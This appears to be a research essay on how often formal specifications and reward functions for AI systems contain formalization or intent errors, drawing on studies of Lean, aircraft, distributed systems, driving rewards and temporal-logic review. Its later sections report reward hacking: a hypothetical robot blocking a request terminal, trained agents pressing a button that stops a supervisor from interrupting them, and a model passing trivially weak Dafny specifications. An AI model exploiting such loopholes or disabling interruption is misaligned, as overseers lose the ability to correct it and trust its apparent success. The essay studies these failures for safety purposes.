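Formalizing a question can also reveal that nobody had stated it properly. Problem 978 concerns polynomials that have whole-number coefficients and cannot be factored into simpler polynomials. For such a polynomial f of degree k, the original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n. A number is m-power-free if no m-th power of a whole number above 1 divides it, so 12 is 3-power-free but not 2-power-free, since 2² divides it.

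After several attempts to state this in Lean, the question acquired three conditions:

- k is greater than 3.
- k is not a power of two.
- No prime p has a power p^(k − 2) that divides f(n) for every n.

The first condition rules out a trivial case. If k is 3, f(n) must be 1-power-free, which means that no whole number above 1 divides it. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and a polynomial of degree 3 takes those values at most six times. A polynomial that violates the third condition is:

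f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

Here k is 5. Any product of five consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 8, or 2³, so no value of f is 3-power-free. The original question therefore had an easy negative answer, unrelated to what mathematicians wanted to know.

Other conditions were known but had been left out. In *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (1953), Erdős assumed that the coefficients have no common factor and that the leading one is positive. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, the documentation page for the Lean statements, does not require a positive leading coefficient, but the later version does.

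This case supports a counterargument to the claim that borrowed rates understate the risk. Formalizing forces the author to decide what is wanted where an English sentence could stay vague, so it may remove intent errors that would otherwise have survived. It can also improve the English version. The maintainer of the Erdős problems website regularly clarifies the English wording after people find faults through formalization.

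But when people formalize a requirement, they only have to make decisions about what the formula mentions. Nothing in G(request implies F deliver) prompts the person writing it to think about cancellations. The mathematicians also had the advantage of working on a famous question, where a trivial answer is a sign that the wording is wrong.

### Aircraft requirements

Engineers have reported the same benefit. Ampo, Hamilton and their colleagues describe three projects that modelled spacecraft fault-protection requirements while those requirements were still changing. Each project used the findings to improve its informal requirements, and the engineers considered the effort worthwhile.

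*Proving the Shalls*, by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, gives a more detailed account. Their flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and issues commands to correct the difference. Engineers wrote 281 requirements in English and built a separate model of the system's behaviour. They translated each requirement by hand into CTL, a logic of branching futures, and used a model checker to test whether the model satisfied it. Most translations took a few minutes, and all had one of two simple forms.

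One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if that mode is not already selected. The model checker found two exceptions. A more important event at the same moment could override the switch, and the backup half of the system ignored the switch. The formula correctly translated the English requirement, but the requirement itself was wrong, so the engineers added both exceptions to it.

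Miller and colleagues thought the exception for the backup half had probably taught the engineers little, since they already knew it. The more important discoveries were that some combinations of simultaneous inputs could leave two modes active, or none when one was needed, so the team gave the inputs an order of priority.

The team found "numerous errors" in the requirements and the model but gave no count, so the error rate for the 281 requirements is unknown. A count would have covered only disagreements between the requirements and the model, because the check would pass if both contained the same wrong assumption.

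When a check exposes a disagreement, people still have to decide which side is wrong. Miller and colleagues tried to prove that the system never ignores a pilot who presses the flight director switch, which turns the guidance display on and off. The proof failed, because the system ignores the switch if the aircraft is flying too fast and the display is already on. The team wrote this exception into the theorem, and the proof then succeeded. But the proof cannot establish whether a pilot should be able to turn off the display at such a moment, because that depends on what people intend the system to do.

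### Verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did count errors. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that run a service across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

| Part of the system | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
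| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |

One of the specification bugs was a formalization error. A test program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but the check repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it always passed.

The other bug was that the specification of a system called IronFleet did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. If the service handled payments, a customer whose request arrived twice could then pay twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not aimed to guarantee exactly-once execution. Fonseca and colleagues still considered it a bug, because applications generally expect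 that behaviour. These specifications therefore contain one intent error if judged by what applications expect, and none if judged by what the developers intended.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. One system was built on the assumption that the network never lost or duplicated messages, but it used a kind of connection that can do both. The delivery robot's labelling function is similar, because a proof about "deliver" is useful only if the code reports deliveries correctly. Fonseca and colleagues note that the parts with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines. At that size, 16 bugs in three systems would be very roughly one to three per hundred lines, close to the rates that inspectors find in ordinary code.

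### Reward functions written by experts

The closest measurements for AI objectives concern reward functions. A reward function is code that gives a system a number at every step, and the system learns to make the total as large as possible. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used this method to train self-driving cars. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate totals, seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

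A second test measured how much risk each function accepts. Let S be the total for a successful trip, I the total for staying parked, and C the total for a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance of success p satisfies:

I = pS + (1 − p)C

If S is 100, I is 0 and C is −50, then p is one third, so the function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost two trips out of three. To allow no more than one crash in a million trips, C would have to be about −100 million. Even the strictest of the nine functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant.

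Presumably none of the designers wanted a car to crash rather than stay parked, so these are mostly formalization errors. Intent errors appear elsewhere in the review. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function encouraged a style of driving instead of a result, for example by penalizing lane changes. Such a penalty does what its designer intended, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably.

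The nearest thing to a measured frequency of intent errors in AI objectives is 13 out of 19, or 68%. The figure is uncertain because Knox and colleagues had to judge each case, and some designers may have knowingly added the rewards counted as errors to speed up training. It also covers only what the functions contain, not what they omit. Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in driving, including passengers' comfort and obedience to the law, and a function that omits one of them scores driving without regard to it. Even official measures such as miles per collision cover only two of the eight.

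*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a study in which thirty experts wrote reward functions for a fixed task. They had to train a simulated agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function for this task needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a function whose best strategy differed from the best strategy for the task.

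Booth and colleagues stated the goal in advance, so the 53% excludes intent errors, as the spreadsheet and LTL rates do. Many of the experts judged how good each situation was in itself, whereas the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. A moderate reward for not being thirsty looks sensible, but over 200 steps an agent may collect more by standing next to the water than by walking to the food.

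The experts could also train agents and revise their numbers, as most designers do. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error for their latest reward function, as had all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. Trial and error removes errors that show up in the behaviour the designer happens to observe.

These percentages do not transfer directly to logical specifications, because many errors in reward function code are wrong weights on outcomes, and an LTL formula has no weights. One hazardous state violates G(not hazard), however many parcels the robot delivers. Intent errors transfer more easily, since they arise before anyone chooses a notation. A ban on lane changes is as misguided in LTL as in a reward function, and it is stricter in LTL because no other benefit can outweigh it.

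Logic does not remove the need to decide how much risk is acceptable, either. Suppose a customer has made a request, and the robot follows whichever policy is most likely to satisfy both of its formulas. Staying parked is certain to violate the delivery formula, so setting out is the better policy even if the robot has only a 1% chance of delivering without ever entering a hazardous state. In Knox and colleagues' equation, S is 1 while I and C are both 0, which makes p zero. The robot will therefore accept any risk of a hazard short of certainty rather than stay parked. Each formula translates its sentence faithfully, but the author never wrote down that safety comes before delivery.

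## Finding errors when there is no test oracle

A programmer tests a program by running it and comparing its output with the right one. This requires a test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is right. If the program has a specification, testers can derive the right outputs from it, and *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) calls the oracle problem less pernicious in that case. But the specification itself has no further document to be checked against. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, writes that it has no oracle "other than the user". Errors in the delivery robot's formulas can be found only by comparing them with what people want from the robot, which is not in a form that a machine can compare with a formula.

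Programs also have implicit oracles, such as crashes and hangs. According to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), these work without any specification but can miss faults that silently produce a wrong result. Most spreadsheet errors are silent in this way. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) calls the lack of an oracle probably the most serious problem in testing spreadsheets by running them, because a complex spreadsheet usually calculates things nobody has calculated before.

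Spreadsheets have partial oracles. The two sides of a balance sheet must be equal, and a bid of $12 for a stone wall is obviously wrong. An LTL formula only sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable, so it produces no total to reconcile and no number that could look odd. This advantage may be modest, though, because Panko found no evidence that checking whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable removes many errors, or even the most serious ones. Reconciling totals depends less on judgement, but the totals still agree if the same wrong figure enters both.

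### How many errors inspectors find

Let e be the base error rate and d the share of errors that checking detects. If people correct every error they detect, then:

residual error rate = e(1 − d)

At an error rate of 4% per symbol, checking that detects 70% of errors leaves 1.2% of symbols wrong, and checking that detects 20% leaves 3.2%. Panko's collections give these values of d for code and spreadsheets:

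| Material and inspectors | Share of errors found (d) |
|---|---|
| Code, one inspector | 20% to 40% |
| Code, a team | 60% to 80% |
| Spreadsheets, one inspector (average of nine experiments) | 60% |
| Spreadsheets, a team of three (one experiment) | 83% |

The averages hide large differences between errors. In one experiment that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Detection rates were below 10% for three of the errors and below 40% for half of the 14. Detection also varies with inspection speed and formula length. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites a study in which hasty inspections found errors in 1.3% of lines of code and unhurried ones in 2.0%. It also cites an experiment in which inspectors missed far more errors in long spreadsheet formulas than in short ones.

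The figure for teams of three comes from Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, in which sixty students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone they found 63% of the errors. If three people missed errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, but the groups found 83%. The groups found no errors that a member had not already found alone. Experiments with code show the same shortfall. In one that Panko cites, individuals found 23% of the errors and teams of three found 44%, less than the 54% expected if they missed errors independently. Groups may have dropped some correct finds, but more likely some errors are hard for everyone to see.

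Repeated review achieves less when some errors are much harder to find than others. Two independent rounds of checking that each detect 70% of errors would reduce an error rate of 3% to 0.27%, which is within Panko's range for tested code. But suppose that half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The first round finds 50% of all errors, and the second finds only 18% of those that remain. Programmers partly avoid this problem by running the program, which exposes errors that readers overlook, but a second round of checking a specification is often just another reading.

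### People checking temporal logic

Many researchers recommend temporal logic because people can supposedly read it and see what a system will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. Siu and colleagues then tested it using signal temporal logic (STL). In STL, for example, G[0,30](distance > 1) means that the distance stays above 1 from time 0 to time 30.

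The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting the red players, who stood still. Each of 62 participants saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses.

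Participants chose correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who always chose the first answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They did well on valid specifications and worst on those that allowed a loss, which they misjudged more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A specification that is too weak also permits good plans, so this habit would lead people to accept specifications that a safety review should reject. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed answers collected by Greenman and colleagues about whether given runs satisfy LTL formulas.

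Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the specification as a decision tree helped significantly. Familiarity with formal methods helped slightly, but the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore little use for deciding which formulas to check again.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Their 55 participants judged longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols, in a simpler game. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. The only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to support their answers by drawing three winning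 routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". Software told one of these groups whether each route satisfied the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, which averaged 65% overall. Without feedback, 34% of the routes that people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But understanding the formula was not enough either, because when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had presumably found three winning routes and taken them as proof that the specification was valid, although this did not show that the other permitted routes would win. One participant used a better method,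 which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that tried to get caught while obeying the rules.

Guessing could account for more of the 65% than of the 60% for spreadsheet inspectors, who have to point to the wrong cell, which is hard to do by luck. If people in the STL experiment knew the answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65, so k is 30%. That would put d for logic near the level of a single code inspector. If 4% of symbols were wrong to begin with, inspection would leave 2.8% wrong.

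This is a rough estimate based on mostly inexperienced people working in a single session. Professionals would have more time, more practice and software to help them, and many of their formulas would be shorter. But the experimenters told participants exactly what counted as winning. Hurley and colleagues point out that real stakeholders' intentions are less well defined, so a reviewer of a real objective would have to work out the goal as well as the formula.

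### Whether anything can satisfy the formulas

Software can check a specification without a system to compare it with. The simplest checks test whether at least one run satisfies a set of formulas (satisfiability), since otherwise no system could meet them, and whether at least one run violates them (non-validity), since otherwise they require nothing. Failing either check is the closest equivalent in logic to a program crash. The checks are good at finding contradictions between formulas, even when the formulas are far apart, but all nine wrong delivery formulas discussed earlier pass both.

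Realizability is a stricter check. Its input also states which propositions the system controls and which the environment controls, and it asks whether the system has a strategy that satisfies the formulas whatever the environment does. Suppose that one engineer bans the robot from the lobby and another requires it to go there after every request:

- G(not lobby)
- G(request implies F lobby)

A run without requests satisfies both formulas, so the pair is satisfiable. But the pair is not realizable, because customers decide whether to make requests, and a single request makes the formulas incompatible.

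A realizability check rejects two of the nine wrong delivery formulas. It rejects G(request and F deliver) because the robot cannot force customers to make requests, and it also rejects the version with "if and only if". If the check includes a model in which a delivery takes several states, it also rejects the three formulas that require immediate, next-state or never-ending delivery.

The check accepts all three formulas in which the author dropped or replaced the G. They are weaker than the correct formula, so any strategy that satisfies the correct formula satisfies them too. For the same reason, satisfiability and realizability checks, which find errors that stop a system from working, cannot expose a specification whose only fault is that it is too weak. The missing G, the most common mistake in the surveys, is a fault of this kind because it lets the system do less than it should.

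### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

A vacuity check can find some specifications that are too weak. Its input is a model of the system and a formula that the model satisfies. The checker replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the model again. If the formula still holds, that part did not affect the result. In G(request implies F deliver), replacing "F deliver" with "false" gives G(not request). If the model satisfies this, no request ever occurs in it, so the original formula holds vacuously.

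The check sometimes finds a missing G. Without the G, the formula is "request implies F deliver", and the same replacement turns it into "not request", which concerns only the first state. If the robot always starts with no request waiting, the new formula holds and the software issues a warning. If the model allows a request in the first state, "F deliver" matters there, and the check doesn't find the mistake.

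Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, who developed an early vacuity check for hardware, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design (cited in Gurfinkel and Chechik, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, 2010). Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the formula, the design or the model of the environment. For example, a correct delivery formula passes vacuously if an engineer forgets to let the simulated customers make requests. The 20% therefore shows how often a successful check meant less than the engineers thought, not how often the formulas were wrong.

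The IBM check replaced only one part of each formula. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, replaced every proposition in turn. One formula they tested, for a circuit that multiplies numbers, required that valid inputs give a valid output. The simpler check had reported nothing wrong, but 20 of the 24 replacements left a formula that still held. The causes were a missing input in the model of the environment, a possible overflow in the circuit, and an unnecessary condition in the formula, since the output was always valid.

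Replacing more parts also produces more false alarms. Purandare and Somenzi give an example in which the software flagged a correct formula only because a shorter one meant the same thing.

Before there is a system or a model of one, software can still look for parts that could never matter. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula inherently vacuous if some part of it can take any value without changing what the formula means. One of their examples is:

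G(busy implies F grant) and G(not busy implies F grant)

The two halves together require a grant again and again, whether or not the system is busy, so "busy" is irrelevant. Whoever wrote this probably intended a distinction that the formula doesn't express. Fisman and colleagues prove that finding irrelevant parts is no harder, in the worst case, than checking satisfiability, or realizability for systems that respond to an environment. But a formula can be wrong even when every part of it matters, and none of the nine wrong delivery formulas is inherently vacuous.

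### Example runs and the Bosch study

When a system violates a formula, the checking software can return a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the formula. When the system satisfies the formula, some tools return a witness, which is a run where the formula holds and all its parts matter. A person then checks whether the run matches what they intended. Beer and colleagues found that witnesses exposed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that had passed non-vacuously. Those formulas were at most 80% of the total, so witnesses exposed problems in at most 8% of all formulas, in addition to the 20% that passed vacuously.

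A witness reveals an error only if the run looks wrong. For the delivery formula without G, a natural witness has a request in the first state and a delivery soon after, which is what the author wanted. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that barely satisfy the specification. In STL, software can calculate the margin by which a run satisfies a formula, so it could search for such runs automatically.

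People also need to understand the runs that a tool returns. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all with some experience of formal methods, about inconsistent specifications, where the requirements for a system's components do not fit those for the whole. Thirty engineers (73%) found it at least slightly hard to identify such specifications. Of the 39 who rated how hard it is to understand the inconsistency once they know where it is, 30 (77%) found it at least slightly hard, including seven of the 11 self-described experts.

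These are opinions about difficulty, so they give no value for d. One engineer wrote that the contradiction between x < 10 and x > 20 is easy to spot when they appear together, but hard to find if one of them concerns y and another part of the specification links x to y. Software is good at finding such contradictions. Another engineer thought the key question was whether the model or the specification was wrong, which software cannot decide.

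Kaleeswaran and colleagues also asked 13 engineers to try a tool that identifies the violated requirement and highlights the relevant steps in the counterexample. Most thought it helped them understand better and faster than the raw output did. They had all seen the raw output first, and there was no control group, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Tests for a specification

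Someone writing a specification can write down examples in advance instead of waiting for a tool to return a run that reveals an error. Lahiri describes a method that checks a specification against pairs of inputs and correct outputs. If the specification rejects a correct output, it is too strong. Software then changes each output to a wrong one, and if the specification accepts many of the wrong outputs, it is too weak.

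In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, even when the inputs are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and the right result is [2, 3]. The automated method found this error and several others that the reviewers had missed.

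A single example can expose a missing G in the same way. The author describes a run with no request in the first state, a request in the fifth and no delivery, and marks it unacceptable, but the faulty formula accepts it. The method depends on which examples people think of and on whether the wrong outputs resemble mistakes a real system would make.

How well tests catch errors also depends on who decides which outputs are right. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), the labels for the tests come from a reference program, which a language model may have written. If that model misunderstood the requirement, the tests contain the same misunderstanding. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of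 AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This approach suits formulas well because software can find a run that satisfies one candidate but not the other, such as the delivery formula with and without G. The user then has to judge only that run.

The small facts that people prove to test a Lean definition serve the same purpose. Trying to prove that 3x² + 5x + 7 is a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials, because the proof would have been impossible. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Someone writing the robot's specification could similarly include a test that arriving with an empty tray does not count as "deliver". But someone who thinks of that case while writing the test would probably have thought of it while writing the definition, so tests work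 best when a different person writes them.

### Provers as auditors

Automated provers can look for faults that nobody thought to test for. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on its whole collection and on new submissions, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. Inspecting the results mainly reveals unfaithful statements. A short proof of a famous open problem usually means that the Lean version is too weak, and a disproof of a known theorem means that the Lean version is wrong.

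This works because mathematicians know roughly how hard each problem should be and, for solved problems, the answer. That knowledge serves as a partial oracle, like the expected size of a bid. When a prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the result doesn't show whether the statement is faithful. In ten runs at each of two search budgets, AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in the audited sample, although the audit found four that cannot be proved as stated.

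The equivalent for an AI objective would be to search for an easy way to satisfy it. An engineer could check whether a robot that never moves can satisfy the formulas. If the G is missing, it can do so whenever there is no request in the first state. The engineer recognizes this as a fault only because everyone knows that a delivery robot has to move. When the objective is new and complicated, it is harder to say in advance which strategies are suspiciously easy.

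### Comparing the formula with the sentence

None of the checks so far uses the English requirement unless a person brings it in. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, used language models to compare the specification directly with the English requirement. Part of their test set comes from small programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers attach a logical specification to each program and software proves that the program meets it. The set includes 182 cases in which the program passed verification even though its specification disagreed with the English requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described removing the last.

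A model checking a specification against the requirement "remove the first element" may read that meaning into the specification because it has just seen the requirement. Amster and colleagues therefore had one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement.

Accuracy here is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Across Dafny and three languages for mathematics, the single question scored between 80% and 84%, and the two-step method scored between 88% and 93%. For Dafny, the two-step method detected 94.5% of the faulty cases and wrongly rejected about 8% of the faithful ones. The faults were deliberate changes to correct pairs, which may be easier to recognize than natural mistakes. In a related experiment, the advantage of the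 two steps almost disappeared with the strongest model. Still, the detection rate is far better than people achieved with STL. Human reviewers could take the same precaution by writing down what a formula means before they read the requirement.

### Why intent errors mostly pass through

This comparison uses the English sentence as the oracle, so it does not detect an error in the sentence itself. The engineer from the earlier example, who never thought of cancellations, wrote G(request implies F deliver). The formula is satisfiable and realizable, all its parts matter, and its witnesses show ordinary deliveries. Its back-translation, "every request eventually leads to a delivery", matches the engineer's sentence. A test would expose the error only if somebody included a cancelled request among the examples, which the engineer who forgot cancellations is unlikely to do.

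The checks do find an intent error when it conflicts with something else in the specification. Suppose a colleague adds a rule that the robot must never deliver a cancelled parcel. A realizability check now reports that a customer can make it impossible to obey both rules by placing an order and cancelling it at once. This shows only that two people wrote conflicting rules, not what customers want. If the colleague had also forgotten cancellations, the check would have found no conflict.

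Checking therefore changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose that 100 formulas contain 28 formalization errors and 10 intent errors, and that checking removes 90% of the formalization errors and 10% of the intent errors. About 12 errors would remain, nine of them intent errors, so the share of intent errors would rise from about a quarter to about three quarters. Checking would catch 69% of all the errors, which is in the middle of Panko's range for teams that inspect code.

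## What happens when a system optimizes against a faulty specification

An error rate doesn't measure how much harm each error does. In a spreadsheet, the harm depends on the arithmetic. The students who left half of each wall-building crew out of their calculations bid too low, whether or not anyone gained from the mistake.

An AI system that learns to satisfy a formula searches many policies for one that earns the highest reward. Suppose 1,000 policies satisfy the formula and one of them is harmful. Picking at random would select the harmful policy 0.1% of the time. If using less energy earned a higher reward, the search would always select the harmful policy if it used the least energy, and never if another policy used less. The harm from an error therefore depends less on how much bad behaviour the formula permits than on whether any of that behaviour earns a higher reward than doing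 the job.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward.

### From a formula to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system on numerical rewards, but an LTL formula only gives a verdict on a whole run. Engineers therefore usually translate the formula into an automaton, a state machine that keeps track of what still has to happen. The automaton for G(request implies F deliver) needs only two states:

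| Current state | After a request without a delivery | After a delivery | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Delivery owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| Delivery owed | Delivery owed | Nothing owed | Delivery owed |

Training usually uses episodes that end, such as one shift for the delivery robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the shift ends with nothing owed and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of satisfying the formula. If a run never ends, the formula holds if the automaton returns to "nothing owed" infinitely often, and engineers can reward each visit to that state. The robot also needs the automaton's state as an input, because an empty corridor looks the same whether or not a delivery is owed.

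Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses an equivalent method. After each step, software rewrites the formula into the part that remains to be satisfied. After an unanswered request, the remainder is:

F deliver and G(request implies F deliver)

After a delivery, the remainder is the original formula again. The two remainders correspond to the automaton's two states.

A single reward at the end of a shift gives a learner little guidance, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping. In Bacchiani's version, each situation has a value Φ, and the added reward at each step is the change in Φ. Over H steps these rewards add up to Φ(H) − Φ(0), because the intermediate values cancel. The final value depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula. This shaping can make a good policy easier to find, but it does not change which policies are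 best, so it cannot correct a faulty formula.

### A robot that prevents requests

Suppose the robot serves its customers well, but on 5% of shifts somebody makes a request too late for a delivery before closing time. The robot then satisfies the delivery formula with probability 95%. If it instead parks in front of the terminal where customers place requests, nobody can make one, the automaton never leaves "nothing owed", and the probability is 100%. A parked robot also satisfies G(not hazard). Blocking the terminal therefore earns more reward than serving customers, so training favours it.

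This formula faithfully translates "every request leads to a delivery", with no symbol left out or swapped. The error is one of intent, because a human courier would understand without being told that stopping people from asking does not count. The formula also permits a milder shortcut. One delivery satisfies every outstanding request, so the robot can ignore customers all day and make a single delivery after the last request.

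The author could add a rule that the robot must not block the terminal, but the rule would need a definition of "block" and would still permit the robot to frighten customers away. Letting customers place requests by phone may be a better remedy than changing the logical specification, because the robot would have far fewer ways to prevent those requests.

A weak formula does not always favour bad behaviour. Bacchiani proves that a policy that satisfies a stronger formula with certainty also earns the highest possible reward under any weaker formula that follows from it. A policy that never fails to deliver would therefore be among the best even if the author had forgotten the G. An idle policy would earn the same reward under the weak formula, so the outcome depends on which policy uses fewer resources or is easier to learn. In the terminal example, honest service cannot reach 100%, and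 the weak formula gives the worse behaviour a higher reward.

### Failure and apparent success

Engineers notice when a specification is too strong, because good policies earn little or no reward and training fails. When it is too weak, the system earns full reward and passes any test that measures only whether runs satisfy the formula. The audited sample from *Formal Conjectures* contained both kinds of error.

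Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured both effects on AI provers. They tested two provers on 20 benchmark problems with proven defects that made the statements impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

Failure can be a sign of a faulty specification, but it does not identify the cause. Each prover still failed on at least 17 of the 20 problems after the corrections, so an engineer who saw only the original scores of zero could have blamed the difficulty of the problems. Bacchiani found the reverse case in a grid where an agent has to visit coloured squares in order. The formula was satisfiable, but agents rewarded only for satisfying it failed in all 28 training runs, some of which lasted up to two million episodes. All 28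 runs succeeded with shaped rewards. An engineer who saw only the failures might have concluded that the formula was too strong and weakened it.

The distinction becomes less clear when the system can change the conditions under which a rule applies:

| Formula | Cheapest way to satisfy it | Result for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| request implies F deliver (too weak) | Do nothing, unless a request is waiting at the start | Apparent success |
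| G(request implies F deliver) | Prevent requests, if possible | Apparent success |
| G(request implies deliver) (too strong) | Prevent requests, since instant delivery is impossible | Failure, or apparent success if the robot can prevent requests |
| G(hazard) (missing "not") | Stay in a hazardous state | Obviously wrong behaviour |

With the third formula, the robot fails if customers can always make requests, and somebody corrects the formula. If the robot can block the terminal, blocking it becomes the only way to satisfy the formula, so the excessive demand gives the robot a reason to use the loophole. The fourth error is easy to notice and does little harm in a simulation, but on a real robot somebody may get hurt before anyone notices it.

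### What trained systems have done

Few experiments have trained systems on formal objectives and then looked for exploited gaps. Bacchiani's comes closest to the robot example. In FrozenLake, a standard test environment, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani marked one square "act" and another "reset" and used this formula:

F goal and G(not hole) and G(act implies F reset)

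The last part has the same form as the delivery formula. An agent can visit "act" and later "reset", or it can avoid "act" and never have to visit "reset". Both routes take eight moves and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, Bacchiani ran a vacuity check on each successful run, with "false" in place of "reset".

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three kinds of reward. Of the 50 rewarded only for satisfying the formula, 44 avoided the obligation more than equally successful agents did on average, and the mean difference across all 50 was 24 percentage points. Agents with shaped rewards were 17 points below average. The groups differed only in how the same formula was turned into a reward, so two teams with identical specifications and test scores could end up with robots that treat requests differently.

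Avoiding the obligation was harmless in this grid, and a designer might prefer it. The formula isn't always the cause of avoidance. In a taxi simulation where a maintenance warning required a visit to a garage, every agent avoided the warning, including those whose reward ignored the formula. Avoidance is still a risk because a perfect score doesn't show what the agent would do after a warning. Bacchiani recommends running tests that force the triggering condition to occur, and preferring policies that have shown they can meet the obligation.

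A formal objective succeeded in another grid from the same experiments. There, the agent could earn more of the ordinary reward by pressing a button that prevented a supervisor from interrupting it. Of 50 agents trained on that reward, 47 pressed the button. None of the 100 agents trained on a formula that included G(not button_pressed) did. The formula worked because its author knew about the button. These were all small environments in which Bacchiani could calculate the best policy exactly, and it is uncertain how often the same patterns appear in larger systems.

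The evidence of exploitation is clearer in programming. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward came from Dafny's verifier, with partial credit for programs that compiled but did not pass verification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

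Tan then read some of the programs. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program returned 0 and passed. Another specification contained a helper function that calculated the right answer, and the model's program called that function. The verifier was correct to accept both programs, because they satisfied their specifications.

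Tan examined only five tasks in detail, so the share of the improvement that came from weak specifications is unknown. For later experiments, Tan had a language model rate 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with faithful, non-trivial specifications that did not reveal too much of the answer. Similar training on these tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Removing easy tasks must account for part of the drop from 58.1%, so the drop overstates the effect of the loopholes.

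Optimization can also produce weak specifications when a system writes its own. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for specifications that a program provably meets. Without a safeguard, "ensures true", which accepts any result, can receive a higher reward than a meaningful specification whose proof fails. The method therefore gives such trivial specifications no reward.

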